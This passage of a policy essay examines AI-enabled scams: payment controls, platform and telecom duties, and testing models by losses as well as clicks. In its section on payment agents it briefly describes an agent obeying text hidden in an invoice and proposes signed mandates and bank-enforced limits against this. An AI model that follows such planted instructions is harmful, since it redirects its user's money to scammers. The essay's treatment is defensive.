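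Developers and governments broadly accept this division of labour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes "societal readiness" measures alongside the company's own controls. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* treats resilience as the last layer of protection after technical safeguards. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition gives resilience a critical role and notes that misuse is especially hard to prevent or trace when anyone can download the model.

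Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended their argument to oppose what they call extraordinary government intervention, in an essay introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Stephen Downes, a Canadian technology writer who disagrees with the essay, summarises its main objections to such intervention, which are that it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens those who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal process of government.

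Payment rules do well on two of these tests. Fraud losses are real and counted every year, and the refund rule went through years of consultation. But the rules burden people who are not responsible for the fraud, including the banks that pay refunds and the honest customers whose payments they delay. If that burden is acceptable for a bank, the fact that an AI developer or a social media company did not commit the fraud is not enough reason to spare it a modest one.

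### Harm that involves no payment

Payment controls can't help when the criminal wants something other than money. Anthropic describes a group, probably linked to Russian intelligence, that used AI to run phishing campaigns against Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The group copied whole mailboxes and took over WhatsApp accounts, but the victims made no payments that a bank could have blocked. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists other criminal uses, such as defamation and fake intimate images, where publication causes the harm.

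The dating apps show a subtler gap in payment controls. Thousands of people, some of them ill or in distress, confided in software they believed was a person. A refund for the coins would not undo that, and such purchases would seldom look unusual to a bank.

Stolen passwords and card details are a weaker example, because most thieves want to turn them into money and payment controls can limit how much they get. In 2025 British banks recorded 3.2 million cases in which criminals used stolen card details to buy things remotely, more than twice as many as in 2016. Losses were still slightly lower than in 2016, at £423.5 million, because the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Banks may have become faster at blocking stolen cards, or criminals may have chosen smaller purchases to avoid notice. Either way, losses did not rise with the number of cases, which is what a good payment control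 should achieve.

The objection is much stronger when thieves want data. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, then threatened to publish what they had taken. A name check or a warning would have made no difference to the ransom payment, because the company knew whom it was paying and why.

Fraud may also be a poor guide to more dangerous kinds of misuse. A society can tolerate some successful scams because it can count them, refund the victims and adjust the rules, but a single engineered pandemic might be catastrophic. Dangerous biology is also easier to recognise in a request than fraud is. Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher's work on bird flu in its stronger models, leaving only the weakest ones, which provided mostly clerical help.

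Even in biology, filters on the model had limits. Anthropic's filters let through work on redesigning toxins, partly because the same research could lead to painkillers, and the company concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening purchases of the materials, which would be the equivalent of a payment control.

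Comparing the two fields suggests that, as a general rule, policy should act at the first step where criminal use looks different from honest use. In many scams, that step is the arrival of money in a mule account. In biology, it may be the request to the model or the order for materials, and for a fake intimate image, it is probably the request or the upload.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether past experience is a guide at all. Its author accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. If that is right, controls built for human scammers could fail suddenly once software can run a whole scam, open the accounts and adapt to each new rule. The author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because rapid progress makes strong defences more urgent.

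### Which duties suit which firms

AI developers can see patterns across many accounts, so their duties should focus more on those patterns than on individual messages. Gressel and colleagues recommend checking whole conversations for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. A developer could also check who its largest customers are. A business that sends millions of messages in the voices of invented people should have to show what it sells and tell users they are talking to software.

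Developers may also hold information that would help banks stop fraud. Scammers paste conversations with their victims into chatbots, and the Poipet network told victims to make deposits and send back screenshots as proof. Some of those conversations probably contain the details of mule accounts or crypto wallets. If a developer passed these details to the banks concerned on the day it found them, the banks could freeze the accounts before more victims paid into them. OpenAI already shares threat signals with industry partners and the authorities, though it does not say whether banks are among them. A duty to share these details would need strict limits on what developers may search for and keep, because the same conversations contain victims' private information.

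Making developers pay part of each refund would be a mistake at present. Usually nobody can tell which model a scammer used, or whether they used one at all. Liability would also give developers a reason to read far more of their customers' conversations, and scammers would move to private models.

Platforms are better candidates for sharing the cost. Suppose a scammer pays a social media company £5,000 to run a fake investment advert and victims lose £50,000. The company keeps the £5,000 and bears none of the losses. If it had to cover 20% of them, it would pay £10,000, so rejecting the advert would be more profitable. Any share above 10% would be enough in this example, provided the company expected to get caught. The company might then reject honest small advertisers too, like a bank that holds too many payments, so the regulator would need to watch for that.

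Victims should not have to work out who was at fault. The European plan seems kinder than Australia's because the victim's bank refunds her first and then pursues the platform.

A platform can block some scams without having to recognise fakes. UK Finance says that lists of registered investment firms and government agencies are helping to reduce investment and impersonation scams. If a platform accepted investment adverts only from listed firms, a scammer would have to get onto the list or hijack a listed firm's account. But losses to investment scams still reached a record in 2025, and many of these scams start with an ordinary post or a private message instead of an advert.

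Telecoms firms should block calls that falsely display a bank's number, which would make the £4,000 call much less convincing. They can also help banks judge payments, as British mobile networks do by sending banks information in real time through a scheme called Scams Signal. A long call from an unknown number just before a large payment to a new payee would be a useful warning, and nobody would have to listen to the call. This would not cover calls through messaging apps, where the app's owner would have to provide the signal.

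Payment providers are well placed to handle refunds, holds and limits because they hold the money. They could make more use of warnings from other firms. When a developer or platform reports that an account belongs to a scammer, the bank should act within minutes, given how quickly the Lloyds mule accounts were emptied. These reports can also name honest people, so the bank should pause incoming money, investigate, and give the account holder a quick way to object.

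Some of what makes scams work is outside the control of all these firms. Bruce Schneier's *Use of Generative AI in Scams* quotes a primer arguing that scams also exploit conditions such as insecure employment, and so need social as well as technical remedies. Money mule recruiters who advertise fake jobs rely on the same insecurity.

### Testing for payments as well as clicks

AI developers test whether their models could help criminals, and researchers run trials like those on phishing. Most of these trials end when someone clicks or, in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, installs a harmless app. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that installing the app does not predict financial loss.

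A test that stops at the click can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose that researchers try two models on 1,000 people each, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People who click or reply | 300 | 100 |
| People who try to pay | 10 | 30 |
| Payments that get past the bank's controls | 2 | 20 |

Model A writes more attractive messages, but model B is better at keeping people engaged and coaching them past the bank's warnings. Model A looks more dangerous by clicks because it gets three times as many, but people lose ten times as much money to model B.

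Researchers could run such a test without taking anyone's savings by giving each volunteer £50 in a mock bank account, to keep if it is still there at the end. Over several weeks, volunteers would handle a series of requests, some genuine and some from an AI scammer that replies to questions and objections. They would know that the study involved some deception, but not which requests were false. Researchers would randomly assign a third of them to a banking app with no controls, a third to one that shows warnings, and a third to one that holds large payments for a day. The mock app in the experiment by Akesson and colleagues could be a starting point.

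The test would mainly measure how many people tried to pay the scammer, how many payments went through, and how many genuine requests people refused. About 430 volunteers in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the share who lost money, and a large bank or AI developer could easily afford that. People will take more risks with £50 of somebody else's money than with their own savings, so the test would be better at comparing models and controls than at predicting real losses.

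The results would also show where to spend effort. If a one-day hold stopped nearly all payments in scams run by the strongest model, restricting that model would add little protection against this kind of scam. If the model could still persuade people to pay after the hold, banks would need firmer controls, and its developer would have a stronger reason to restrict it.

### AI agents that pay for their users

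When software pays on a person's behalf, a scammer no longer has to persuade a human. Training in spotting scams could not help the small-business owner in the earlier example, whose AI agent obeys text hidden in an invoice that she never sees. Better models should resist such tricks more often, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on thousands.

The safeguard has to be part of the payment instruction. One form is a signed mandate, a digital instruction stating whom the agent may pay, how much and until when, with a signature the bank can check. Google published such a design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the mandate lists the accounts of the owner's regular suppliers, the hidden text fails, because the new account is not on the list and the agent cannot add it without her signature.

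When a mandate has to be looser, for example to let an agent shop around, a spending limit reduces the damage. An agent that may pay any invoice under £1,000 could lose nearly £20,000 to 20 false invoices in a month. A monthly limit of £5,000 would cap the loss at that amount, however many false invoices arrive. The bank has to enforce the limit, because text that can redirect an agent's payments might also make it ignore its own rules.

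British banks already offer something similar. Under a variable recurring payment, a customer authorises another firm once to take payments from her account within limits she has agreed. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) reports less fraud on these than on single immediate payments. This is only weak evidence that limits work, because customers have mostly used variable recurring payments to move money between their own accounts, which gives scammers little to exploit.

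Mandates also give scammers something new to ask for. A caller who can talk a customer into a £4,000 transfer can probably talk her into signing a mandate that lets his software take £1,000 a week. Banks should therefore delay new mandates, and increases to existing ones, for at least as long as they delay a first payment to a new payee.
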